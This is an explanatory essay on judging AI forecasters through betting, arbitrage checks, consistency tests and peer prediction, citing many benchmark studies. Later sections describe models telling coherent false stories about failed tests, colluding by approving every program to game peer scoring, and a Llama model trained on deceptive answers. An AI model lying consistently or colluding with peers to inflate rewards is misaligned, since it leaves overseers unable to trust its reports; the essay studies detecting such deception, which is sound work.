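A forecaster who is less accurate than the price can also profit if the forecast is on the right side of the price. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.9, which is badly overconfident but, like the true probability, above the price. The forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.08, but the distance term adds 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08.

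With fixed stakes, the reverse can happen too. Suppose a forecaster bets one dollar on each of two events:

| | Price | Forecast | True probability | Brier advantage over the price | Expected profit on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.0400 | +$0.40 |
| Second event | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.0016 | −$0.50 |

Overall, the forecaster is clearly more accurate than the market but has an expected loss of 10 cents. The second error is tiny in probability, but it applies to every share, and a dollar buys almost 17 shares at 6 cents each. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, the forecaster would buy only 0.04 shares of the second contract and 0.4 of the first, for an expected profit of about 8 cents.

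Even Kelly betting can lose money for a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market. In another example from Gu and colleagues, an event has three possible outcomes with true probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market prices them at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the forecaster assigns them 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score but loses 28% of its bankroll on average. They attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast is correct. But the forecaster also has a worse expected log score than the market (−2.73 against −2.09), and the expected log growth of a Kelly bettor's bankroll equals the difference between those two scores.

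Gu and colleagues prove that essentially only one betting rule guarantees a profit to every forecaster who beats the market on a given proper score, and it is the rule built from that score. The rule works well for trading on a forecast but poorly for eliciting one. At a fixed price, expected profit grows in proportion to the gap between the reported forecast and the price, so a model seeking more profit would exaggerate. They also show that with an automated market maker, the cost of moving the price exactly cancels the distance term in the expected profit, leaving only the difference in scores, so honest reporting is again the best strategy.

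### Accuracy and returns in AI trading tests

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts with returns on the Prophet Arena benchmark, using 1,367 Kalshi events. Every model received the same news and market prices and stated a probability for each contract. A program then spent one dollar on whichever side looked like better value given the model's probability.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Payout per dollar staked |
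|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. The program had to buy one side every time, even when the gap between buying and selling prices was larger than any advantage implied by the model's forecast. Grok-4 ranked above Claude Sonnet 4 on Brier score and below it on returns, but the ranking by returns is unreliable because the 95% margin of error on Claude's payout was 10 cents.

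In Prediction Arena, where models controlled their own trades, GLM-4.7 had the smallest of the six losses on Kalshi (16.0% of its bankroll), although it won only 30.9% of the bets it held until the outcome was known. A Grok 4.20 checkpoint won 51.9% of such bets but lost 20.0% of its bankroll. The two models' win rates differed more on Polymarket, where the models traded for the last four weeks, and GLM-4.7 again lost less. The Grok checkpoint won 71.4% of its settled bets and lost 1.85% of its bankroll, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% of its bets and lost 0.09%.

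A win rate isn't a measure of accuracy, since a trader who buys at 90 cents needs to win more than 90% of the time to profit. Zhang and colleagues didn't collect probabilities, so their results can't separate bad forecasts from bad trading. The models also closed between 51% and 83% of their Kalshi positions early. A trader who plans to sell before the outcome is betting on the future price, so its trades may be weak evidence of how likely it thinks the event is.

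*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on Polymarket contracts from one week in February 2026. Models could skip a market. When they chose to bet, a simulated trader staked up to $10, in proportion to the model's stated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right side 75.0% of the time and made 6.2%. MiMo-V2-Flash, from Xiaomi, was right only 62.1% of the time but made 17.6%. GPT-OSS-120B was right 58.0% of the time and lost 17.8%, twice as much as Trinity-Large, which was right 42.7% of the time.

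MiMo's profit may well have been luck. A few bets on unlikely events returned more than ten times the stake, and the average return per trade was only 0.02 standard deviations above zero. Even over 5,000 independent trades, that average would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero.

The stakes did contain some information, since all seven models had returns 0.9 to 6.5 percentage points higher when stakes followed stated confidence than when every stake was equal. This fits Todasco's finding that larger stakes went with more accurate predictions. But the confidence levels were still poorly calibrated. Every model's average confidence was between 0.81 and 0.87, even for models that were wrong more often than right.

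A training reward can also raise a model's accuracy while lowering its returns. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy improved, but in simulated trading the model earned less than it had before training. A correct answer received the same reward whether the price moved a lot or a little, so the model could gain accuracy on days with small moves while losing money on days with large ones.

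A principal can test whether a model beats the market without letting it trade. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose collecting a direct report and subtracting its Brier score from the market's. As under a market scoring rule, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief, and it scores zero if it copies the price. They calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 about four times as many. Prices and stakes add further noise to profit, so trading records usually need to be even longer.

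### One set of forecasts, five ways to trade

The clearest evidence on staking comes from Wang and colleagues, who replayed Raven-Agent's past Polymarket decisions under five trading rules, using the same forecasts, prices and dates each time. They held each position until the outcome was known, or valued it at the market price if the event was still open.

| Forecasts traded | Stakes | Trades | Return | 95% interval |
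|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that favoured the chosen side | $10 each | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| All that favoured the chosen side | In proportion to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| Those with a gap above five percentage points | $10 each | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Those that passed Raven-Agent's checks | $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
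| Those that passed Raven-Agent's checks | A quarter of the Kelly stake, with limits | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The range from −55.5% to +15.9% reflects both stakes and trade selection, because the best rule also skipped 16 trades. Raven-Agent's checks rejected forecasts made with old prices or low confidence. They also rejected trades when the market had too few offers or too much money was already at risk on the same event. In two pairs of rules that made the same trades, changing only the stakes moved the result from −10.7% to −55.5% and from −4.7% to +15.9%.

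Both changes put more money on larger gaps, but one lost heavily and the other made a profit. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. When a forecaster is often confidently wrong, its largest disagreements with the market include its worst errors, and betting more on them increases the losses. The checks removed some of those errors and lowered the Brier score of the remaining forecasts to 0.258. Kelly's formula also differs in staking more on a given gap when the contract is expensive.

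This is a small test of the researchers' own system, and the intervals assume that the trades were independent. An earlier set of 90 Raven-Agent trades returned 10.9% at fixed stakes. Combined with the 42 later trades, the return is 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. The replay is weak evidence that Raven-Agent can make money, but good evidence that the staking rule can determine whether a set of trades makes or loses money.

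A trade may also add little for a principal who wants to know the system's belief. Raven-Agent's forecasting module outputs a probability, which ordinary code turns into a stake. Anyone with access to the system can read the probability directly, and the trade can only obscure it.

### Results with later models

The models in these tests are now old. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, but not the strongest available. The models traded 56 large US stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, and saw each headline only after its publication time.

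In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. That exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The models' stock picks did about as well as random picks from the same sector on the same day. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

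Stocks don't resolve to "yes" or "no", so these results give no direct evidence about probabilities, but they do show how easily an instruction can change a stake. Adding one rule about holding cash in uncertain markets cut the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. A principal could have mistaken this effect of the prompt for weaker beliefs about the stocks.

The same problem arises with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts, each run by a copy of Qwen3-235B, that traded cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days in early 2026. Users adjusted their agent's settings and wrote its strategy, so two copies could trade differently without disagreeing about any token. Neither this group of agents nor the one that followed it showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move.

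### Markets and polls with human forecasters

Instead of running a market, a principal with many forecasters can ask each one for a probability and combine the answers. Researchers have compared the two methods most carefully using human forecasters, in geopolitical forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll. Traders competed on earnings and poll participants on Brier scores. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But the most accurate forecasts came from polls in which people worked in teams and an algorithm combined their answers. According to Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, the algorithm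 gave more weight to people whose track record and behaviour suggested skill.

A market partly weights traders by skill, because skilled traders gain money and bet more. A simple average weights everyone equally, so it is a weak baseline. The fair comparison is with a weighted poll, and the market had no advantage over that.

The follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), tested whether the choice of method affects accuracy more than the choice of forecasters. It compared markets and polls among elite forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, and among larger groups of ordinary forecasters. The elite groups were more accurate, but there was no statistically significant difference between markets and polls. The data covered 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, according to Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets*.

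*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared market prices with the stated beliefs of the same traders. Before placing each order, traders stated how likely they thought the event was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers combined these statements, giving more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and moved the result further from 50%. The combined statements were at least as accurate as the market prices. Using both was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, because the traders' orders had left out some of what they knew.

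The case for weighted reports should be stronger with AI systems, because a principal can test a model on thousands of resolved questions in a day, whereas the tournaments took years to identify their best forecasters. Asking a model for a probability also takes little effort, so anyone running a market of AI traders can record one with every order, as Dana and colleagues did with human traders. A market is more attractive when other people own the traders and the principal has no record of their accuracy.

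Moving the combined forecast away from 50% helps when forecasters have different evidence, like the two traders whose separate tests together justified a price well above 0.7. It may not help when the forecasters are copies of one model. If ten copies have read the same documents and all report 0.7, they have only one set of reasons, so the best combined forecast is still about 0.7.

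## Arbitrage: profit that needs no knowledge of the outcome

A trader can make money on Kalshi or Polymarket by forecasting better than the price, choosing stakes well or being lucky. It can also profit without forecasting anything, by trading on inconsistent prices. This is called arbitrage. Buying both "bug" and "no bug" for 90 cents in total, as in the earlier example, is a simple case.

### Dutch books

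A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey pointed out that a bettor could make one against anybody whose probabilities break the rules of probability. He mentioned this only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti stated the idea exactly. A set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that at least one probability distribution fits all of them, if and only if there is no Dutch book against it.

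Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to "the program has a bug" and 0.5 to "the program has no bug", and will buy or sell one-dollar contracts at those prices. An arbitrageur sells it one of each:

| Trade | Result if there is a bug | Result if there is no bug |
|---|---|---|
| Sell "bug" for 60 cents | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| Sell "no bug" for 50 cents | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The arbitrageur only has to notice that the prices, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to more than 1. These trades would earn it 10 cents whatever it believed about the bug. A trader who was 90% sure of a bug could expect to make 70 cents by buying "bug" and selling "no bug", so selling equal amounts of both suggests only that the trader has no strong view or doesn't want to take a risk.

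Arbitrage does improve the prices slightly. Moving them to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.41 to 0.405 if there is a bug, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if there isn't. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 theorem showing that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error in every possible outcome. Incoherent probabilities are therefore never the best available, and in this sense good beliefs have to be coherent. But an individual forecast can still get worse, as it does here if there is a bug and the price of "bug" falls from 0.6 to 0.55.

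### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket lists a separate yes-or-no contract for each candidate in an election. If one "yes" contract on every candidate costs less than a dollar in total, a trader can buy the whole set and be sure of a profit, because exactly one of them will pay a dollar. The main risk is that a price may move before all the orders go through.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made 39.6 million dollars from arbitrage in Polymarket contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. The most profitable account made about 2 million dollars over 4,049 transactions, and the largest accounts traded so often that they looked like bots. Almost all the profit came from arbitrage among contracts on the same event. Arbitrage between related events, such as who would win an election and by what margin,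 earned about 0.1 million dollars.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found far less arbitrage profit in the same twelve months, only 291,424 dollars. Most of the difference comes from what each study counted. Saguillo and colleagues grouped an account's trades over about an hour. A trader who buys "yes" at 40 cents and "no" at 50 cents half an hour later has locked in 10 cents, but could have lost money in between and may have been speculating. Gebele and colleagues counted complete sets only if the trader assembled them within ten minutes. They also counted sets that the trader bought and then exchanged within about ten seconds through a Polymarket tool, which turns certain combinations of "no" contracts into cash and "yes" contracts before the event resolves.

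They left out gaps between "yes" and "no" prices on a single contract, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy "yes" at 60 cents as an offer to sell "no" at 40. In a week of order data from May 2026, the "yes" and "no" sides failed to match only 20 times in 308 million messages. The lower figure is the better estimate of profit that needed no forecast, although it may miss some kinds of arbitrage.

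Gebele and colleagues estimate a total profit of 1.12 million dollars over their whole dataset, 97% of it from trades that used the exchange tool. Ten accounts made about three-quarters of the profit from those trades. The typical profit per exchange fell from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, as one would expect if more bots were competing. Some gaps closed within seconds, but 366 of the 624 observed in spring 2026 lasted at least 50 minutes. Traders could profit from most of the gaps only by holding the contracts until the event resolved, which may be why so many stayed open.

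A ranking of traders by profit mixes arbitrage profits with profits from good forecasting. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, examined 1.5 million Polymarket accounts and found that the top 1% made 89.2% of all profits. They argue that past profit can't reliably separate skill from arbitrage or luck. When looking for skilled traders, they excluded accounts that traded both sides of more than 10% of their events.

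A principal with access to a trader's account can separate arbitrage from bets on the outcome more precisely. If the trader holds 100 "yes" contracts and 80 "no" contracts on the same event, 80 pairs will pay a dollar each whatever happens. Only the other 20 "yes" contracts are a bet on the outcome. This calculation misses riskless gains that several traders or forecasters produce by coordinating, since each account may appear to hold only ordinary bets.

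### Imaginary bets against language models

Researchers can also use arbitrage to measure how incoherent a model is, without anyone placing a bet. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

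For each set of 14 answers, a program then found the bets that would guarantee the largest profit per dollar of contracts, counting each contract at its full payout. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The combined event is overpriced by about 0.033, because the first two add up to 0.7833. Buying a third of a contract on each small move and selling a third of a contract on the combination guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. By the same measure, the model that assigned 0.6 to "bug" and 0.5 to "no bug" loses 5 cents per dollar. That loss matches the smallest correction that makes the two answers coherent, which is to lower each by 0.05.

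The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, would have lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar, while the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost 19.9 cents. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. If they followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, so the models differed mainly in how well they estimated how often such returns usually occur. Incoherence also raises the Brier score directly. By the theorem above, it must account for at least 0.003 of Mistral's score, which is noticeable when the models' scores span only 0.019. Some models' training data may also have included the actual returns, which would have made those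 models both more accurate and more coherent.

In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, irrelevant notes in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the answers less coherent. Averaging five attempts helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

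Putting all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, evidently because the model could then make its answers consistent with each other. A principal testing for contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, since coherent answers to a single prompt may show only that the model can do the arithmetic.

The test needs no outcomes, so it also works on questions that won't resolve for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar. A principal may then ask whether a low figure means that the forecasts are good.

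### Whether consistent models forecast better

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten logical rules. One rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A* must equal the probability that *A* and *B* are both true. A model that gives 0.5 to *A* and 0.6 to *B* given *A* should give 0.3 to "*A* and *B*".

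For each group of related questions, the paper treats the model's answers as prices in an LMSR market with *b* set to 1 and calculates the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee. A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5 allows about that much. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs built from forecasting-site questions.

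They then compared each model's violations with its Brier score on questions that had resolved. A positive correlation means that less consistent models forecast worse:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two claims both true | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
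| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check may work best because it requires a model to judge how two events are related, whereas a model can pass the negation check just by recognising that two questions are opposites. But the study covered only a few models, all now old, and better models may simply be better at both forecasting and logic.

A stronger test is to make one model more consistent and see whether its forecasts improve. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its original answer with the one an arbitrageur's trades would have produced. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

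This is consistent with the theorem that coherent probabilities have a lower total error, because the theorem covers all the related answers together and the experiment scored only the answer to the original question. The guaranteed improvement is also tiny when the contradiction is small. For answers of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.0025 per question.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

No real reasoner can be expected to be fully coherent, because finding every contradiction can take more computation than anyone has. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from basic arithmetic, so the rules of probability require you to be as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces full coherence with a standard that a computer program can meet.

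"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices that change each day. A contract on a mathematical claim is worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are computer programs that see the prices and place orders. They can take longer to compute their trades each day, but that time can grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

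A trader's contracts have a value under each combination of true and false claims that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, across these combinations, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one contract a day has money at risk only until the proof appears, and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

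The criterion also covers arbitrage between claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose each contract pays 1 dollar if its claim is true, and a trader spends 5 dollars on ten contracts on one claim at 20 cents and ten on another at 30 cents. If a proof then shows that at least one of the claims is true, the contracts are worth at least 10 dollars, even if no proof ever shows which one.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce prices that meet the criterion. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and chooses prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain.

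In the long run, these prices become coherent and well calibrated. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Coherence alone wouldn't ensure this, since pricing "7" and "not 7" at 50 cents each for every digit is also coherent. The prices become accurate because proofs eventually settle the bets. At those 50-cent prices, a trader that kept betting against 7 would win about nine times in ten, and its gains would grow without limit.

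Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and because the criterion forbids only unlimited gains, prices can be badly wrong for any finite number of days. The criterion defines good reasoning under limited computation but doesn't give a principal a way to find out what an existing model believes.

### Coherent answers that are wrong or dishonest

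Rewarding a model only for coherence gives it no incentive to be accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model on factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit an arbitrageur could make from its contradictions. The typical guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003 per unit staked. But in two of the four runs, the model became more coherent and less accurate. It either assigned a probability of about 0.5 to every claim or gave confident answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

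The arbitrage penalty alone removed contradictions but did not keep the model's answers consistent with the facts. Adding a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known prevented this problem in eight of ten further runs. Accuracy on new facts was then 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty.

A coherent report can still be dishonest. A model that believes the probability of a bug is 0.30 can report 0.90 for "bug" and 0.10 for "no bug" without being open to a Dutch book. If a principal rewards only coherence, this report gets the same reward as the honest one, so the reward doesn't track the model's belief.

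A more elaborate lie can be coherent too. Suppose a model knows that a program failed its tests but answers every question as if the program had passed. Its answers all fit one probability distribution, the one it would hold if the program had passed. Consistency checks can catch a model that lies about the test results in one conversation and answers a related question honestly in another, but not a model that tells the same false story every time.

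## Peer prediction: scoring answers against other models' answers

Peer prediction rewards a model's answers based on how they compare with other models' answers. This may expose false but consistent answers that consistency checks miss. Like those checks, it doesn't require knowing the actual outcome.

Rewarding models for agreeing with each other, the most obvious approach, can punish honesty. Suppose half of all programs are sound and half are flawed, and a reviewing model approves 85% of the sound ones and 45% of the flawed ones. Two models review the same program separately, and nobody will find out whether it was sound. If the first model's verdict is "reject", the program is probably flawed. But reviewers approve so many programs that the second model will still approve this one with probability 0.54. If the principal rewards agreement, the first model does better by answering "approve".

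### Turning an answer into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the original peer prediction method, designed for product reviews. For AI models, the principal uses the first model's answer to forecast the second model's answer, and rewards the first model according to how good that forecast is.

Before hearing from either model, the principal expects the second one to approve with a probability of 0.65. When the first model answers, the principal uses Bayes' rule to update the chance that the program is sound, and from that the forecast. "Approve" raises the forecast to 0.71, and "reject" lowers it to 0.54. The first model receives the log score of this forecast once the second model has answered. If the second model is honest, the first can expect:

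| First model's real verdict | Its answer | Forecast that the second model approves | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 0.71 | −0.60 |
| Approve | Reject | 0.54 | −0.67 |
| Reject | Reject | 0.54 | −0.69 |
| Reject | Approve | 0.71 | −0.76 |

Honesty is better in both cases because an honest answer makes the principal's forecast match the model's own, which a proper score rewards. The model doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as it trusts the principal to update correctly.

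The reward for reading the program is small, though. A model that approves the program without reading it scores −0.66 on average, while one that reads it and answers honestly averages −0.63. Miller and colleagues point out that the principal can make the effort worthwhile by multiplying all the payments by a constant, which doesn't change which answer is best.

### Why honesty isn't the only equilibrium

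The table assumes the second model is honest, so it shows that honesty is an equilibrium. But approving every program is another equilibrium, in which both models score −0.34, much better than the honest average of −0.63. Rejecting every program is a third, in which both score −0.77.

Miller and colleagues recognise that raters could collude. They suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after all answers are in, which makes deals between particular raters harder but doesn't help if all raters approve everything. They also suggest having an outside expert check suspicious patterns. Another option is to have the raters pay each other, so that the payments add up to zero and the group as a whole can't gain by colluding.

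The method also needs a common prior, meaning that the models and the principal start from the same probabilities. Suppose the first model knows that this program came from a team whose programs are sound 90% of the time, but the principal doesn't. Even after privately rejecting the program, the model thinks its peer will approve it with a probability of 0.73. Answering "approve" produces a forecast of 0.71, much closer to the model's belief than the 0.54 an honest answer would produce. The model therefore gets a better expected score by lying (−0.58) than by telling the truth (−0.66). Miller and colleagues suggest asking for this kind of background information separately, ideally before the review.

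A similar problem arises when a model knows how its peers think. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a mixed review panel who can guess how the computer scientists will judge a proposal. A model might likewise find a flaw and know that other models usually miss flaws of that kind. If the principal asks only for a verdict, the model may score higher by giving the answer that best predicts the other models' answers. The method rewards information that a model shares with its peers, even though that information may be wrong.

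### Removing the need for a known prior

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which works even if the principal doesn't know the common prior. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. Participants earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted, and a proper scoring rule rewards them for accurate predictions.

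This works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. In the code review example, a model that rejects a program expects 46% of the others to reject it, while a model that approves it expects only 29% to. If the program is flawed, 55% of a large group will reject it, but the group's average prediction will be about 37%. "Reject" then earns a bonus because it is more common than predicted. If the program is sound, only 15% will reject it, compared with a prediction of about 31%, so "reject" carries a penalty. A model that privately rejects a program thinks it is probably flawed, so it expects to gain by answering "reject".

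Participants must still share a prior, and Prelec's proof assumes a very large group. Later researchers designed versions for small groups.

Multi-question mechanisms get the information they need for scoring from the answers themselves. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) explains that most of these mechanisms use many similar, independent questions to make uninformative answers score lower than honest ones. In a simple version, the score is how often two models agree about the same program, minus how often one model's answer about a program matches the other's answer about a different program. Honest reviewers in the example agree 62.5% of the time on the same program and 54.5% of the time on different programs, so each scores 0.08. If they approve everything, they agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero.

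The principal no longer needs to know the prior or ask for predictions. The table compares the payments for honesty and for approving everything, counting both parts of the truth serum equally:

| Method | What the principal needs | Average payment for honesty | Payment if everyone approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | The correct prior | −0.63 | −0.34 |
| Bayesian truth serum | Each participant's prediction of the others' answers | 0 | 0 |
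| Simple multi-question version | Many similar questions | 0.08 | 0 |

Multi-question mechanisms can still reward useless answers. Two models that always give the opposite of their real verdicts also earn 0.08, and they could earn more by basing their answers on an irrelevant feature that both can see, such as the program's length.

### Peer prediction with language models

These mechanisms were designed for short answers such as ratings. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted peer prediction to long written answers by using another language model to make the forecasts.

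Several participant models answer the same question. One of them is the source, whose answer is being scored, and another is the target. A third kind of model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's exact answer is, both with and without seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The source earns ln 2, or about 0.69, if its answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to the target's answer, and loses the same amount if its answer halves that probability. Participants take turns as source and target, but only their turns as the source count toward their final scores. The expert earns the log score of its two estimates, so it has a reason to report them honestly.

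The researchers first give the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers. They then give it the new question, with or without the source's answer, and calculate the probability it assigns to the words the target wrote. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so most of the score came from the reasoning rather than the final answer.

The method ranks answers but doesn't produce a probability that any of them is right. A principal who wants a probability would have to ask the participants to include one in their answers.

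### The two theorems

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem states that if all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. The proof establishes the claim about payoffs only for participants. Experts would score better if every participant always gave the same answer, because that answer would be easy to predict.

The proof for participants uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. When everyone is honest, a source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Altering its answer can preserve or reduce this information, but can't increase it.

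However, altering the answers does not lower the scores if no information is lost. For example, if every participant swapped "approve" and "reject", and the experts knew this, the scores would be the same as if everyone had answered honestly.

The theorem also assumes that experts' predictions reflect how participants are behaving. In the code review example, models that answer honestly score 0.015 each on average. If they approve everything instead, an expert that accounts for this will predict "approve" with certainty, so the source's answer can't improve the prediction and scores zero. But an expert that still predicts as if the models were honest would give them 0.09 each, six times the honest score. Qiu and colleagues' expert could detect such a pattern from the three earlier examples, but it might not.

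The second theorem allows the priors to differ, as long as they all come from the same distribution. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) × ln((*I* + *L*)/ε + *A*/δ).

Here *I* limits how much one answer can reveal about another, *L* limits how far the priors can disagree, and *A* is the number of possible answers. The idea is that a lie tailored to one listener's prior won't work on a large, varied group.

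If *I* and *L* are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free-form answers of up to about a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem gives little reason to expect their results, and the evidence has to come from the experiments themselves.

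In both theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its "personal answer", whether or not that answer is correct. The method therefore rewards truth only if the truth is what makes participants' personal answers predict each other.

### Restoring honesty with a very small expert

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore that accuracy using peer prediction scores. Four copies of the original Llama model, one of which was told to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring answers to the same question, then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answers.

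This training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It also worked better than training on scores from a judge model, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, which suggests that it restored honesty rather than teaching new facts.

Two features of the experiment made the task easier. Three of the four participants were honest, so an honest answer usually had more honest peers to predict. The researchers also collected all the pairs before training, so the model could not discover new answers that scored well without being true. The experiment shows that a tiny expert can pick out better answers from a mostly honest group, but it is weak evidence that the reward would stay reliable if a model kept searching for ways to raise it.

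### Small experts and larger judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could be used to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were much larger than the expert. The participants were Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

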